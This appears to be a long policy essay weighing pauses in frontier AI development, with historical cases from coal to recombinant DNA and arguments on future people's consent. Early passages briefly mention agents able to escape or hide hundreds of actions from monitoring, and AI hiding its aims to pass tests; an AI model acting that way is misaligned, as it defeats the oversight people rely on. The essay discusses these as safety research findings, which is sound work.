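When people first called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. Bostrom prefers a late pause, after a system capable of superintelligence exists, for the same reason, which is that researchers can learn more from more capable systems.

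OpenAI's eleven-day pause gives this view some support. AI agents found the flaws in the company's defences, and weaker agents might have missed them. The pause shows that researchers with capable systems can do useful work during a short stop.

It is weaker evidence about the danger that worries Amodei most. OpenAI made it harder for a model to escape, which is different from making a model that wouldn't try. The number of repairs doesn't measure risk either, since 18,000 fixes could cover most of a company's weaknesses or a small part of them.

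Outsiders also have trouble confirming the progress. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies are letting evaluators in but not giving them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

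Yudkowsky and Soares would object that lessons from today's models may no longer hold once systems are powerful enough for a failure to be fatal. Nobody can rule this out by testing weaker systems, because a system that hides its aims until it is powerful would pass the tests. The objection shows that a year of good results could make people overconfident, but it doesn't show that extra time is useless.

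If safety research needs capable systems, a long ban would also deprive researchers of them. Sterri and Skjelbred worry that under a ban lasting decades, work on giving AI the right aims could stall. It might even become taboo, because people would expect it to lead to the systems that take their jobs. They hope the labour movement would learn to tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable, but the two can be hard to separate. One common safety technique, training a model on people's ratings of its answers, probably did as much to make chatbots profitable as to make them well behaved.

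Amodei's waiting period addresses part of this problem by letting researchers use new models for safety work from the models' first day. Researchers would have the most capable assistant available, but they would have to rely on it before knowing whether they could trust it.

Nobody knows how fast the risk would fall. To get from 10% to 4% in two years, as in the opening example, it would have to fall by about 37% a year. If it fell by 5% a year, a rate Bostrom uses in one of his examples, reaching 4% would take 18 years, and after two years the risk would still be 9%. Amodei may be right to hope that a year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but the risk would have to fall much faster than 5% a year.

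### Rivals who don't wait

According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei thinks that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If so, Anthropic's six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and a year's delay in the United States alone would use up all of it.

The possibility of losing the lead is a stronger argument against delay if the new leader would be much more dangerous. Suppose that building now carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that a delay would lower the risk to 4% if careful developers stay ahead. If a careless developer's AI would carry a 20% risk, waiting is still safer unless the chance of losing the lead to that developer is above 37.5%. If its AI would carry a 50% risk, the limit is about 13%. So people who think their rivals are only slightly less careful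 than they are have little reason to refuse a delay for fear of losing the lead.

Catching up may also be easier than leading. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, especially if the worry is that China would then push the frontier much further by itself. He agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to slow China down, such as export controls on advanced chips.

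He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If Amodei would still refuse, China can't be his main reason for opposing a pause. This is a good question because an agreement that covered everyone would remove most of the danger from rivals, as long as they all complied.

Bostrom describes more modest possibilities. A developer with a clear lead could use some of it to work on safety, then resume development once a competitor catches up. This needs no treaty or regulator, but a lead of a few months allows only a few months of extra work. If American and Chinese projects were level, the two governments could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. That might allow several months of work on the final system without either side falling behind.

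### A longer wait in a dangerous world

During a delay, a pandemic or a nuclear war could do the damage people feared from AI. Suppose the future after such a catastrophe would also be worth 0, and that a successful AI transition would have prevented the catastrophe. In the opening example, a 6.25% chance of catastrophe during the delay would cut the value of waiting from 96 to 90, and waiting would not be worthwhile if the chance were any higher. That threshold works out to about 3.2% a year for a two-year delay, or 0.64% a year for a ten-year delay.

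These are high figures for existential dangers. At the 0.1% a year used earlier, a ten-year wait lowers the value only from 96 to about 95. The fourth premise seems to hold for a short delay, provided that the delay cuts the risk from AI by six points. If it cut the risk by only one point, a 1.1% chance of some other catastrophe would cancel the gain.

A pause can create a danger if it holds back only part of AI development. Suppose governments forbid large training runs for three years while the computing power a company can afford doubles every year. The first run after the pause could use eight times as much computing power as the last one before it, and better algorithms would add to the jump. Society would have had no chance to get used to the systems in between. In Bostrom's extreme version, the pause lasts until people can build dangerous AI on ordinary home computers, and then no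 government can control it.

A ban on using AI, but not on developing it, has a similar weakness. Sterri and Skjelbred expect that investors would keep funding research while trying to get the ban lifted. As the unreleased systems became stronger, it would be more tempting to release them, and they would then arrive all at once. A similar gap between internal and released models may already exist. Ya Libnan reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. A delay in training, such as Anthropic's, at least slows the growth of that gap.

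Yudkowsky and Soares avoid much of the problem by including computing infrastructure and algorithms in their ban. But a government that has to watch chip factories, data centres and researchers around the world needs far more power than one that checks a few companies. A broader ban therefore makes the pause more likely to become permanent or oppressive.

### Pauses that don't end

Bostrom compares the danger of endless delay to a person who means to go swimming but never gets into the cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, waiting a little longer seems sensible. Delay could also be endless without procrastination. If the decision always belongs to fairly young and healthy people, each new group will have good reasons to leave the launch to the next.

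Competition normally prevents a delay from becoming indefinite, because when one developer holds back, another goes ahead. A worldwide ban would remove that competition. Bostrom also thinks the politics behind a pause matter, because a limited technical measure is easier to lift than a ban that came from a mass movement against superintelligence itself.

In the opening example, a delay with a chance q of becoming permanent is worth 96 − 86q to later people, so a chance of about 7% cancels the gain. The tolerable chance depends on how much the delay improves safety.

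| Risk of catastrophe now | Risk after the delay | Chance of permanence at which waiting stops being better |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 4% | 7% |
| 10% | 0% | 11% |
| 50% | 25% | 38% |
| 95% | 50% | Never |

If the risk is 10% now, even a delay that made AI perfectly safe would not be worth more than an 11% chance of losing AI forever. If the risk is 50%, a delay can be worthwhile even if it is quite likely to become permanent. Much of the argument about whether a ban could ever be lifted is therefore about how dangerous AI is today.

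The kind of pause also matters. A pause in which a leading developer spends its lead on safety has almost no chance of becoming permanent, but it gains only months. A worldwide ban could gain decades, at a much higher risk of lasting forever. A law that required renewal at fixed dates would fall between the two. The pause would end by default, so people who wanted to continue it would have to make their case again.

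A very long delay can lose much less value than a permanent one. Suppose a ban lasted 200 years in a 10,000-year future, and each year under it was worth about a tenth as much as a year after a successful transition. The value of waiting would fall only from 96 to about 94. But if other dangers carried a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, humanity would have an 18% chance of not getting through the ban, and the value would fall to about 77. A ban of that length would then be better than building now only if the risk from AI were well above 10%.

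### Medicine and science from narrower AI

People who support a long delay often hope to keep many of AI's benefits in the meantime. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argues in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. A system that predicts the shapes of proteins may be superhuman at that task, but it can't do much else and doesn't act on its own. He would build powerful tools of this kind and limit computing power to keep developers from combining all three properties.

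The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes a more general system that still doesn't act. His "Scientist AI", which he and colleagues described in 2025, would form theories about the world from data and answer questions with a stated degree of confidence, but would have no goals of its own. Researchers could ask it which experiment would best test a hypothesis and then run the experiment themselves. It could also estimate how likely another AI's plan was to cause harm, and block the plan if the risk was too high.

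Narrower AI has already done useful work, such as designing the lung drug rentosertib. If progress of this kind continued under a ban, a world without advanced AI would be worth more than the 10 it gets in the opening example, and later generations would lose less if the ban never ended. If that world were worth 50, as the example also showed, they could tolerate a 13% chance of a permanent ban instead of 7%.

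Specialised AI could also make waiting easier for people alive now. Bostrom accepts that it might produce treatments for ageing before anyone launches a superintelligence. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI would expose them to less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. That would remove most of the conflict between living and future people over timing.

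Narrow systems can still be dangerous. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that the main question about a powerful AI is how much power it gives to anyone, whether its user or itself. A perfectly obedient system could do terrible harm if a doomsday cult used it. He worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group cause a catastrophe, and he thinks science will probably find some eventually. Researchers have already accidentally made mousepox, a virus related to smallpox, far more lethal. A drug-design tool with no goals could help someone deliberately do the same to a human virus.

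The boundary between tools and agents would also be hard to enforce. A programmer can turn a system that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers automatically. Companies would have a strong reason to do this, because customers pay for work that gets done without their involvement. So a policy of building only tools would need much the same enforcement as a pause, and could fail in many of the same ways.

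Tools would also bring some of the benefits more slowly. Amodei's prediction for medicine assumes AI that can do a biologist's whole job. If people still had to choose the questions and run the laboratory, they would limit the pace of research. The delay would be a serious loss for someone who is ill today, but it would matter to someone born in 2100 only if the slower route took more than about 70 years to produce the treatments she needs.

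## What earlier risky technologies left to descendants

Optimists often argue that later generations will probably gain from AI, as we gained from earlier risky technologies. They say we are richer and healthier because earlier generations took risks with steam, vaccines and nuclear power.

The five cases below include a great success, a clear failure and some mixed results. For each, we can ask what people knew about the risk, who gained and when, what later generations inherited, and whether a slower or safer path was available.

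### Coal and steam

Londoners were complaining about coal smoke centuries before James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In *Coal Smoke and Mortality in an Early Industrial Economy* (2018), Brian Beach and Walker Hanlon attribute about a third of the extra deaths in British cities in the 1850s to industrial coal. Watt could not have known that burning coal would also warm the climate. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius first calculated this effect in 1896 and later wrote that a warmer climate would be good for our descendants.

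The gains from steam came slowly. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004) estimates that steam added little to British growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a hundred years after Watt's invention. Workers may have waited longer than owners. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) reports that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Real wages in 1900 were therefore about 2.5 times their 1780 level, but most people working in 1780 did not live to see much of the increase.

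Allen thinks the delay was part of how growth worked. New machines made capital more profitable, and its owners saved and invested much of their profit. Wages caught up only once there was enough capital to make full use of the new technology.

Other historians find a smaller gap. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, recalculates the rise in output as 39% and notes that wages rose 18% by Allen's own price index. Two rival estimates of wage growth are 35% and 46.5%, though Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them. He also finds that labour's share of income rose from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, so profits grew at the expense of landowners, not workers. Workers' living standards still lagged behind output because the prices of exports such as cotton cloth fell faster than the prices of what workers bought.

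Population growth was probably another cause of the stagnation in wages. Crafts estimates that such rapid population growth would have cut wages by about a quarter in earlier times, and *When Did Growth Begin?* also attributes the stagnation to population growth. If this is right, British workers' long wait for higher wages is weaker evidence about AI than people often suppose.

For a while, Britain may have been able to industrialise more slowly without coal. In *Fossil Capital*, Malm argues that cotton mills switched to steam even though water power was abundant and consistently cheaper. The University of Glasgow's *Water scarcity drove steam power adoption during Industrial Revolution, new research suggests* describes a study that partly contradicts this. Most counties used no more than 14% of their water power, but the crowded rivers around Manchester, the centre of the cotton industry,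 had none to spare. Mill owners could have built elsewhere, at some cost. But water power could not have run railways or steamships, so it could have replaced coal only in the early decades, when nobody knew about climate change, the strongest reason to avoid coal.

Average income in Britain is now more than ten times its level in 1800. Coal was not the only cause, but Britain probably could not have industrialised on that scale in the 19th century without it. Coal has also produced nearly half of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. David Archer and colleagues estimated in 2009 that 20–35% of such emissions will still be in the air after the oceans have absorbed their share, which takes 200 to 2,000 years.

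Even if warming eventually cost Britain a fifth of its income, its people would still be about eight times richer than they were in 1800. A farmer in Bangladesh has received much less of the wealth and may suffer more from the warming.

### Smallpox

In the 18th century doctors could protect people from smallpox by inoculation, scratching matter from a smallpox sore into the skin. This usually caused a mild case, but it could kill, and the patient could infect others. During the Boston epidemic of 1721, about 5,800 people caught smallpox naturally and 844 died, about one in seven. The physician Zabdiel Boylston and his colleagues inoculated fewer than 250 people, of whom six died, about one in 40. The gap is large, though the comparison isn't exact because the two groups may have differed in health and wealth.

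In 1760 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli calculated how much risk from smallpox inoculation was worth taking. By his figures, removing smallpox would raise life expectancy at birth from 26 years and 7 months to 29 years and 9 months. Inoculation would therefore lengthen the average life if it killed fewer than about 11% of those inoculated (1 − 26.6/29.75). Bernoulli put the actual risk at about 0.5%. Bostrom's 97% threshold for AI comes from the same kind of calculation. The mathematician Jean d'Alembert objected that a person may reasonably care more about a danger of dying this month than about a few extra years in old age.

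Edward Jenner described vaccination in 1798, using cowpox, which is much milder than smallpox. By the 1960s, vaccination killed about one in a million people vaccinated for the first time in the United States. The World Health Organization began an intensive campaign to eradicate smallpox in 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Smallpox had killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century.

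Later generations gained enormously from smallpox inoculation, and the people who took the early risks mostly gained too. Vaccination, a safer method, eventually replaced it, but a Bostonian who decided in 1721 to wait for the vaccine would have waited 77 years. Some danger remains, because laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold the smallpox virus and most people born since 1980 have no immunity.

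### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, which allowed more powerful and efficient designs. The danger soon became obvious when the additive poisoned workers at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey. Most of those poisoned had convulsions and five died, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*. Production stopped briefly, then resumed.

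Scientists also foresaw the slower danger to the public. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* reports that in April 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before people noticed. *'Gift of God'*, a history of the controversy, describes how officials and scientists came under pressure to play down the hazard. According to *Ten myths about leaded gasoline*, a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good reason for a ban in 1926 but strongly recommended further independent tests, which didn't take place until the 1960s.

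Safer fuels than leaded petrol were available from the start. Rival oil companies were already making high-octane petrol without lead by refining it differently, and ethyl alcohol also prevented knocking. In *Charles F. Kettering and the Development of Tetraethyl Lead*, Kovarik finds evidence that General Motors first saw leaded fuel as a step towards alcohol, in case oil ran short. The company dropped the idea when oil turned out to be plentiful. In *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline*, Kovarik says that executives falsely claimed there was no alternative, and that challenges to the industry had no influence for about 50 years.

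*Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites an estimate by McFarland and colleagues that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points in total from childhood exposure to leaded petrol, or about 2.6 points per person.

Phasing out leaded petrol helped quickly. When Shanghai began to do so in 1997, 57.8% of its children had blood lead levels above the threshold at which the World Health Organization recommends action. The figure fell to 25.7% a year later and 5.8% by 2006, according to *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy*. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

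Drivers and their children gained from better engines. But alternatives to lead could have provided most of that gain without the poisoning, so later people gained almost nothing from the choice of lead.

### Nuclear fission

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and that the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb project, thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than take such a chance. The writer Pearl Buck later reported that Compton had set a limit of about three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive, that meant an expected 7,000 deaths. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, said there was no real probability to estimate, because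 the calculations showed that ignition was impossible.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculations in an August 1946 report. They compared the energy that fusion would release in hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. Where they were unsure, they assumed the more dangerous case, for example that nitrogen nuclei fused every time they collided hard enough.

Even so, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest, a factor of about 1.6, at temperatures above 100 billion degrees. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that point, and another form of radiation loss would have stopped the reaction anyway. But the report ends by calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and good experiments were lacking.

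Häggström calls the decision to test the bomb the one striking predecessor of today's gamble on AI. He compares the last sentence of the 1946 report with OpenAI's call for further research into the risks of GPT-4, a model it released anyway. The comparison is useful, but the report came out 13 months after the first test, so the physicists could not have ignored its warning. They relied on similar wartime calculations, and later work confirmed the result.

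In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of about six million tonnes of TNT. The force was 15 million tonnes because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, and the fallout poisoned Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. An error that large could have been fatal in the earlier calculation of whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

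Physicists foresaw the other dangers early. In June 1945 a committee under James Franck warned the US government that using the bomb could start an arms race. By March 1947 Reines was estimating, in *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, how many atomic bombs it would take to contaminate the air. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms, and the two countries never reached the agreement that the slower path required.

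Nuclear power has been good for health on the whole. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that it had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971 by replacing fossil fuels. But later generations will have to guard its waste, some of which stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Fission also made nuclear weapons possible, and countries still hold about 12,000 warheads. We can't yet say whether fission has made later generations better off, because a nuclear war could outweigh all its benefits.

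### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, a risk nobody knew how to measure.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous, and as far as anyone knows, they did. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for potentially more dangerous experiments. Some experiments had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines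 in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as experience suggested that the dangers were smaller than scientists had feared.

Human insulin made by modified bacteria went on sale in 1982, and a hepatitis B vaccine made in yeast followed in 1986. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter calling for the pause, came to see it as an overreaction. He may have been right that the danger was overstated, but the pause did little harm. Even if the pause and the early rules delayed insulin by two years, a diabetic born in 2000 was no worse off.

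The participants at Asilomar worked under helpful conditions. A small number of laboratories could do the research, public agencies funded most of it, and few people had much money at stake. The participants also left biological weapons off the agenda, while the Soviet Union was beginning a secret programme to develop them with the new methods. Later generations inherited both better medicines and better tools for making dangerous germs.

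### What the record supports

| Technology | What people knew of the risk | Who gained, and when | What later people inherited | Slower or safer path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and steam | Smoke from the start, warming from 1896 | Owners first, workers mostly after 1840 | Much higher incomes and a warmer climate | Water power, for a few decades |
| Smallpox inoculation and vaccination | Death rates measured early | The people treated, almost at once | No smallpox, but little immunity if it returns | Vaccination, from 1798 |
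| Leaded petrol | Clear warnings by 1925 | Manufacturers and drivers, at once | Damaged health and polluted soil | Other fuels, from the start |
| Nuclear fission | Ignition studied in advance, arms race foreseen | Wartime Allies, then electricity users | Low-carbon power, waste and weapons | Proposed in 1946, but never agreed |
| Recombinant DNA | Suspected, but not measured | Researchers, then patients from 1982 | New medicines, and tools for making pathogens | A short pause, which scientists took |

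Later generations gained a great deal from the smallpox campaign and recombinant DNA, and most people in them probably gained from coal and steam. These cases are good evidence against the idea that new technology brings later generations only risks. Restrictions on a technology can also cause deaths, as a ban on inoculation in 1721 would have.

But the historical record provides much less evidence about haste. People who argue that we gained from a gamble usually compare our lives with a world that never had the technology. The results look worse when compared with a slower or safer path. Leaded gasoline left later people worse off than other fuels would have, and the pause in some recombinant DNA research before the Asilomar conference deprived them of almost nothing.

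### Histories that only survivors can write

Arguing from the past has a more basic problem. If an earlier technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to include it in the table. *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, argues that this makes people underestimate the risk of the kinds of disaster that would have prevented them from existing.

Suppose a certain kind of disaster has an even chance of striking any civilization and kills everyone in nine out of ten civilizations it strikes. Of 100 civilizations, 50 would escape the disaster and five would live through it. Only five of the 55 surviving civilizations, or about 9%, would have such a disaster in their history, so an estimate based on the survivors' records would put the chance of it striking at about 9% instead of 50%.

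Teruji Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) argues against the idea that our estimates of past risks are biased because we could only have observed a history in which we survived. An older example from the philosopher John Leslie helps explain why. If 50 marksmen fire at you and you survive, you could not have observed any other result, but you would still be right to suspect that they meant to miss. In the same way, our survival may be evidence that past technologies weren't very dangerous.

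When the possible risks are large, it matters a lot whether we count our survival as evidence that past gambles were safe. Suppose you start out thinking it equally likely that five past gambles carried no risk of extinction or that each carried a 50% risk. If each carried a 50% risk, the chance of surviving all five was 1 in 32. Counting survival as ordinary evidence therefore lowers the probability that the gambles were dangerous from 50% to about 3%, while giving it no weight leaves the probability at 50%.

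The dispute matters much less for smaller risks. If dangerous gambles carried a 2% risk each, survival would lower the probability that the gambles were dangerous only from 50% to about 47%, even if survival counts as ordinary evidence. To rule out a 10% risk by the usual statistical standard, we would need 29 survivals, enough that the chance of surviving them all by luck falls below 5%. We don't have 29 comparable cases. Of the five technologies here, only fission clearly led experts to consider beforehand whether a single experiment might kill everyone, and the laws of physics ruled that out.

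Selection can also distort the record when only some people die. Ocean-going ships helped make Europe rich, but by one estimate about 90% of the people of the Americas had died by 1600, mostly from diseases the ships brought. A history of shipping written by descendants of those who benefited could easily leave out the people who died.

### Mistakes people can correct

Leaded petrol was a disaster, but humanity survived it, learned from it and banned it. All five technologies left survivors who could change course, though they could not undo the deaths. An existential catastrophe would permanently remove that chance, so past success at correcting mistakes is a poor guide to the risk of one.

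In a hypothetical example, a society tries 20 inventions, each with a 90% chance of doubling its wealth and a 10% chance of halving it. A typical society has 18 successes and two failures, and ends up about 65,000 times richer. If each failure instead meant extinction, only 12% of societies would survive all 20 inventions. The survivors would be about a million times richer and would never have seen an invention fail, so their record would be better even though their gambles were more dangerous.

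Our history includes failures that we survived, such as the use of lead. This suggests that most past inventions were gambles people could survive losing. The two sides disagree about whether AI is the same kind of gamble, and we can't settle that from the historical record.

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far we have drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and various grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. He calls their total effect "overwhelmingly positive". But the urn might contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and we can't put a ball back once we have drawn it.

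Luck may have limited the spread of nuclear weapons. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are so hard to make that few countries have managed it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physics had allowed anyone to build a bomb from common materials. In 1930, nobody could have known that physics ruled this out. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes his hypothesis that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world gets much better at preventing dangerous acts and cooperating globally.

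A rule from the 18th-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough estimate of the risk that remains after a run of safe draws. If you start out knowing nothing about an urn and draw n balls without finding a black one, the chance that the next is black is 1/(n + 2). After 1,000 safe draws, that is about 0.1%, which supports the optimist's confidence in an ordinary invention. But the same rule gives about a 50% chance of at least one black ball in the next 1,000 draws.

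The rule also assumes that every technology is alike. That is a bad assumption about AI, which many of the people who study it consider unusually dangerous. The average across technologies is only a starting point when you have information about a particular one.

Unlike someone drawing balls from an urn, scientists can sometimes inspect an invention before they release it, as they did before and after Asilomar. The order of the draws also matters, since a new virus is less dangerous in a world that can already make vaccines quickly. Both points favour working on safety before capability where possible, but they also mean that an invention which looks black today could turn out grey later. AI itself might protect people from some black balls, as those who hope for existential security assume.

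### Working for people who come later

Long before anyone worried about AI, philosophers complained that later generations got too much of the benefit of progress. In his 1784 essay on universal history, Immanuel Kant found it strange that earlier generations seem to toil only for the sake of later ones, as if putting up a building in which only the last generation will have the good fortune to live. He thought this was unavoidable if individual humans die while the species slowly develops its abilities.

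In *From the Other Shore*, written after the failed revolutions of 1848, the Russian writer Alexander Herzen angrily asked whether living people were condemned to be caryatids, carved figures holding up a floor for others to dance on. He distrusted any goal so distant that the people working for it would never reach it. If Allen is right about wages, British workers in the early 19th century had good reason to agree, because the profits from their work paid for the machines that made their grandchildren richer.

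Kant and Herzen assumed that later people would benefit, which is the opposite of the no-gain premise. The historical cases show that this assumption was often right, though leaded petrol and global warming show that later people can also inherit harms.

Their complaint applies to delaying AI. A ten-year wait for safer AI would mostly benefit distant generations, while some people alive now would die of diseases that AI might have cured, and they would have the most reason to repeat Herzen's question.

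## Whether future people would consent to the risk

British mill workers in the 1820s could at least complain that their grandchildren would get most of the benefit of their work. Someone who will be born in 2100 can't complain about today's AI development or agree to it. People who favour haste could reply that we can work out what she would say:

1. Rational future people, if we could ask them, would accept a gamble with good enough odds.
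2. The gamble on frontier AI has good enough odds.
3. Imposing a risk on people doesn't wrong them if they would rationally have accepted it.

If all three claims are true, developers who go ahead don't wrong later generations, even if the gamble fails. Doctors reason in a similar way when they operate on an unconscious patient who would have wanted the operation.

### What the unborn could agree to

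The word "consent" covers several different things, and most of them require a person who already exists.

| Kind of consent | Example | Could the unborn give it? |
|---|---|---|
| Actual: the person agrees beforehand | A patient signs a form | No |
| Tacit: the person shows agreement by acting in a certain way when free not to | A boxer climbs into the ring | No |
| Hypothetical: the person would agree under specified conditions | An unconscious patient would want a blood transfusion | Perhaps, if we can tell what they would say |
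| Retrospective: the person approves afterwards | A patient wakes up and thanks the surgeon | Only if they come to exist, and only as approval |

Someone born in 2100 may use AI every day, but that won't mean she tacitly agreed to the risks people took to build it. David Hume made a similar point in 1748 about citizens who supposedly consent to their government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man who was carried onto a ship in his sleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea.

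Approval after the event isn't really consent. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, cites the example of a thief whose victim later approves of the theft. The approval doesn't turn the theft into borrowing. A right to refuse would give people very little protection if others could act first and find out later whether they objected.

Gunderson is just as critical of people who object to a technology because future generations haven't agreed to it. A person who doesn't exist can't fail to consent, and the objection would apply even to preventing a devastating inherited disease. Parents also make choices that greatly affect their descendants, such as which country to live in, and no one thinks they need their descendants' permission. So the unborn's lack of consent isn't by itself an objection to frontier AI, and the case for the gamble has to rest on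 hypothetical consent.

A guardian can sometimes consent on another person's behalf, but this works best when the guardian knows what the person would have wanted. Nobody knows what people in the distant future would want. As Gunderson points out, a guardian can still act in their best interests, but that means judging what would be good for them rather than what they would choose.

### What a rational person would want to know

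A patient hasn't given informed consent to an operation if the surgeon hid the fact that a safer one would be available next month. A rational future person would likewise want to know the alternatives before agreeing to a gamble on AI. In the opening example, if she cared only about expected value, she would accept "now" over "never" but refuse it if "later" were also available. Whether the odds are good enough therefore depends on which alternative the gamble is compared with.

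Whether a future person would consent to the risk would also depend on how much she disliked risk. In exchange for the same increase in growth, Jones's planner accepted a 35% risk of extinction when its risk aversion was low, but only 1.9% when it was high. Neither attitude is irrational, so rational people could disagree about how much risk to accept.

People also differ in what they value. Gunderson considers a version of the argument that relies on goods anyone would want, such as intelligence or a good memory, but replies that for any such good we can imagine someone with reason to reject it. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas observed that a powerful memory can be a curse for someone with things to forget. Still, hardly anyone would refuse a cure for a painful disease, so the argument works better for medicine than for a world in which machines do most of the work.

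Because of the non-identity problem, a particular person who will exist only if the gamble succeeds could accept even a very high risk of extinction, so asking her doesn't help. We would have to ask about later people in general, and decide whether missing out on existence counts against a gamble.

### An agreement nobody made

Even if we could show that future people would accept the gamble, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would deny that they had agreed to it. He writes in *The Original Position* that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all".

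In one of Dworkin's examples, two people are playing poker when they discover that a card is missing. One wants to abandon the hand and says that the other would have agreed before the game to a rule requiring this. The other refuses because he is about to win. Dworkin thinks that abandoning the hand is fair because the rule is sensible, not because of an agreement the player never made.

Suppose you own a painting and don't know its value. On Monday you would have sold it for $100, but on Tuesday you learn that it is worth far more. It would be unfair for a court to make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday because you would have accepted that price on Monday. Similarly, suppose a woman in 2100 would have accepted the gamble as developers described it in 2026, but then learns that they skipped a cheap safety test. She still has a complaint, even though she would have accepted the gamble before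 she knew about the test.

Dworkin allows that hypothetical agreement matters for an unconscious man who needs a transfusion. If the man would have agreed at the time, the doctor was acting in line with what he already wanted. But people who don't yet exist don't want anything, so it's hard to extend the exception to them.

If Dworkin is right, the claim that future people would agree to the risk can at most draw attention to some other reason for taking it, such as its expected benefit to them. That reason has to justify the gamble without relying on consent.

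### When hypothetical consent still matters

Enoch (2017) argues in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* that Dworkin's objection is right in some cases and wrong in others. He first answers the related worry that hypothetical consent never helps to justify an act. For example, an unconscious patient would agree to a transfusion because she wants to live, so it may seem that her wish to live justifies the treatment by itself.

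Enoch replies that she might agree for many reasons. She might fear death, love her family or want to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor doesn't need to know which reason she would have. It may be enough that she would say yes.

Enoch compares two unconscious patients to show that the answer a person would give can matter. Both would refuse a transfusion if they were awake, one out of deep religious commitment and the other because he is afraid of needles. Surviving would be equally good for both. Enoch finds it more troubling to treat the religious patient, because her refusal expresses who she is. The other patient may see his fear as a nuisance.

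He concludes that actual consent protects two aspects of autonomy.

- Nonalienation means living in line with your own deepest commitments. Hypothetical consent can sometimes protect this, because other people can treat you as those commitments require even when you can't speak.
- Sovereignty means having the final say over matters that are yours to decide. Hypothetical consent can't protect this.

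Enoch illustrates sovereignty with a dinner where his daughter won't pass him the salt because she is worried about his health. His deepest commitments aren't at stake, but it is his body and his dinner, so the decision should be his. He thinks sovereignty is also very important in politics, since a dictatorship would still be a dictatorship even if it governed in line with everyone's deepest commitments.

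This is a serious problem for anyone who says that people alive today would accept the gamble if they were rational. Living people can answer for themselves, and many would want the final say. A developer who overrules them can't claim to respect their sovereignty by appealing to what they would have said under better conditions.

Sovereignty seems less relevant for the unborn when the choice is made, as Enoch thinks it is for unconscious patients, because the unborn have made no decision that could be overruled. But a lock-in that stopped them from governing themselves would deny them the final say throughout their lives.

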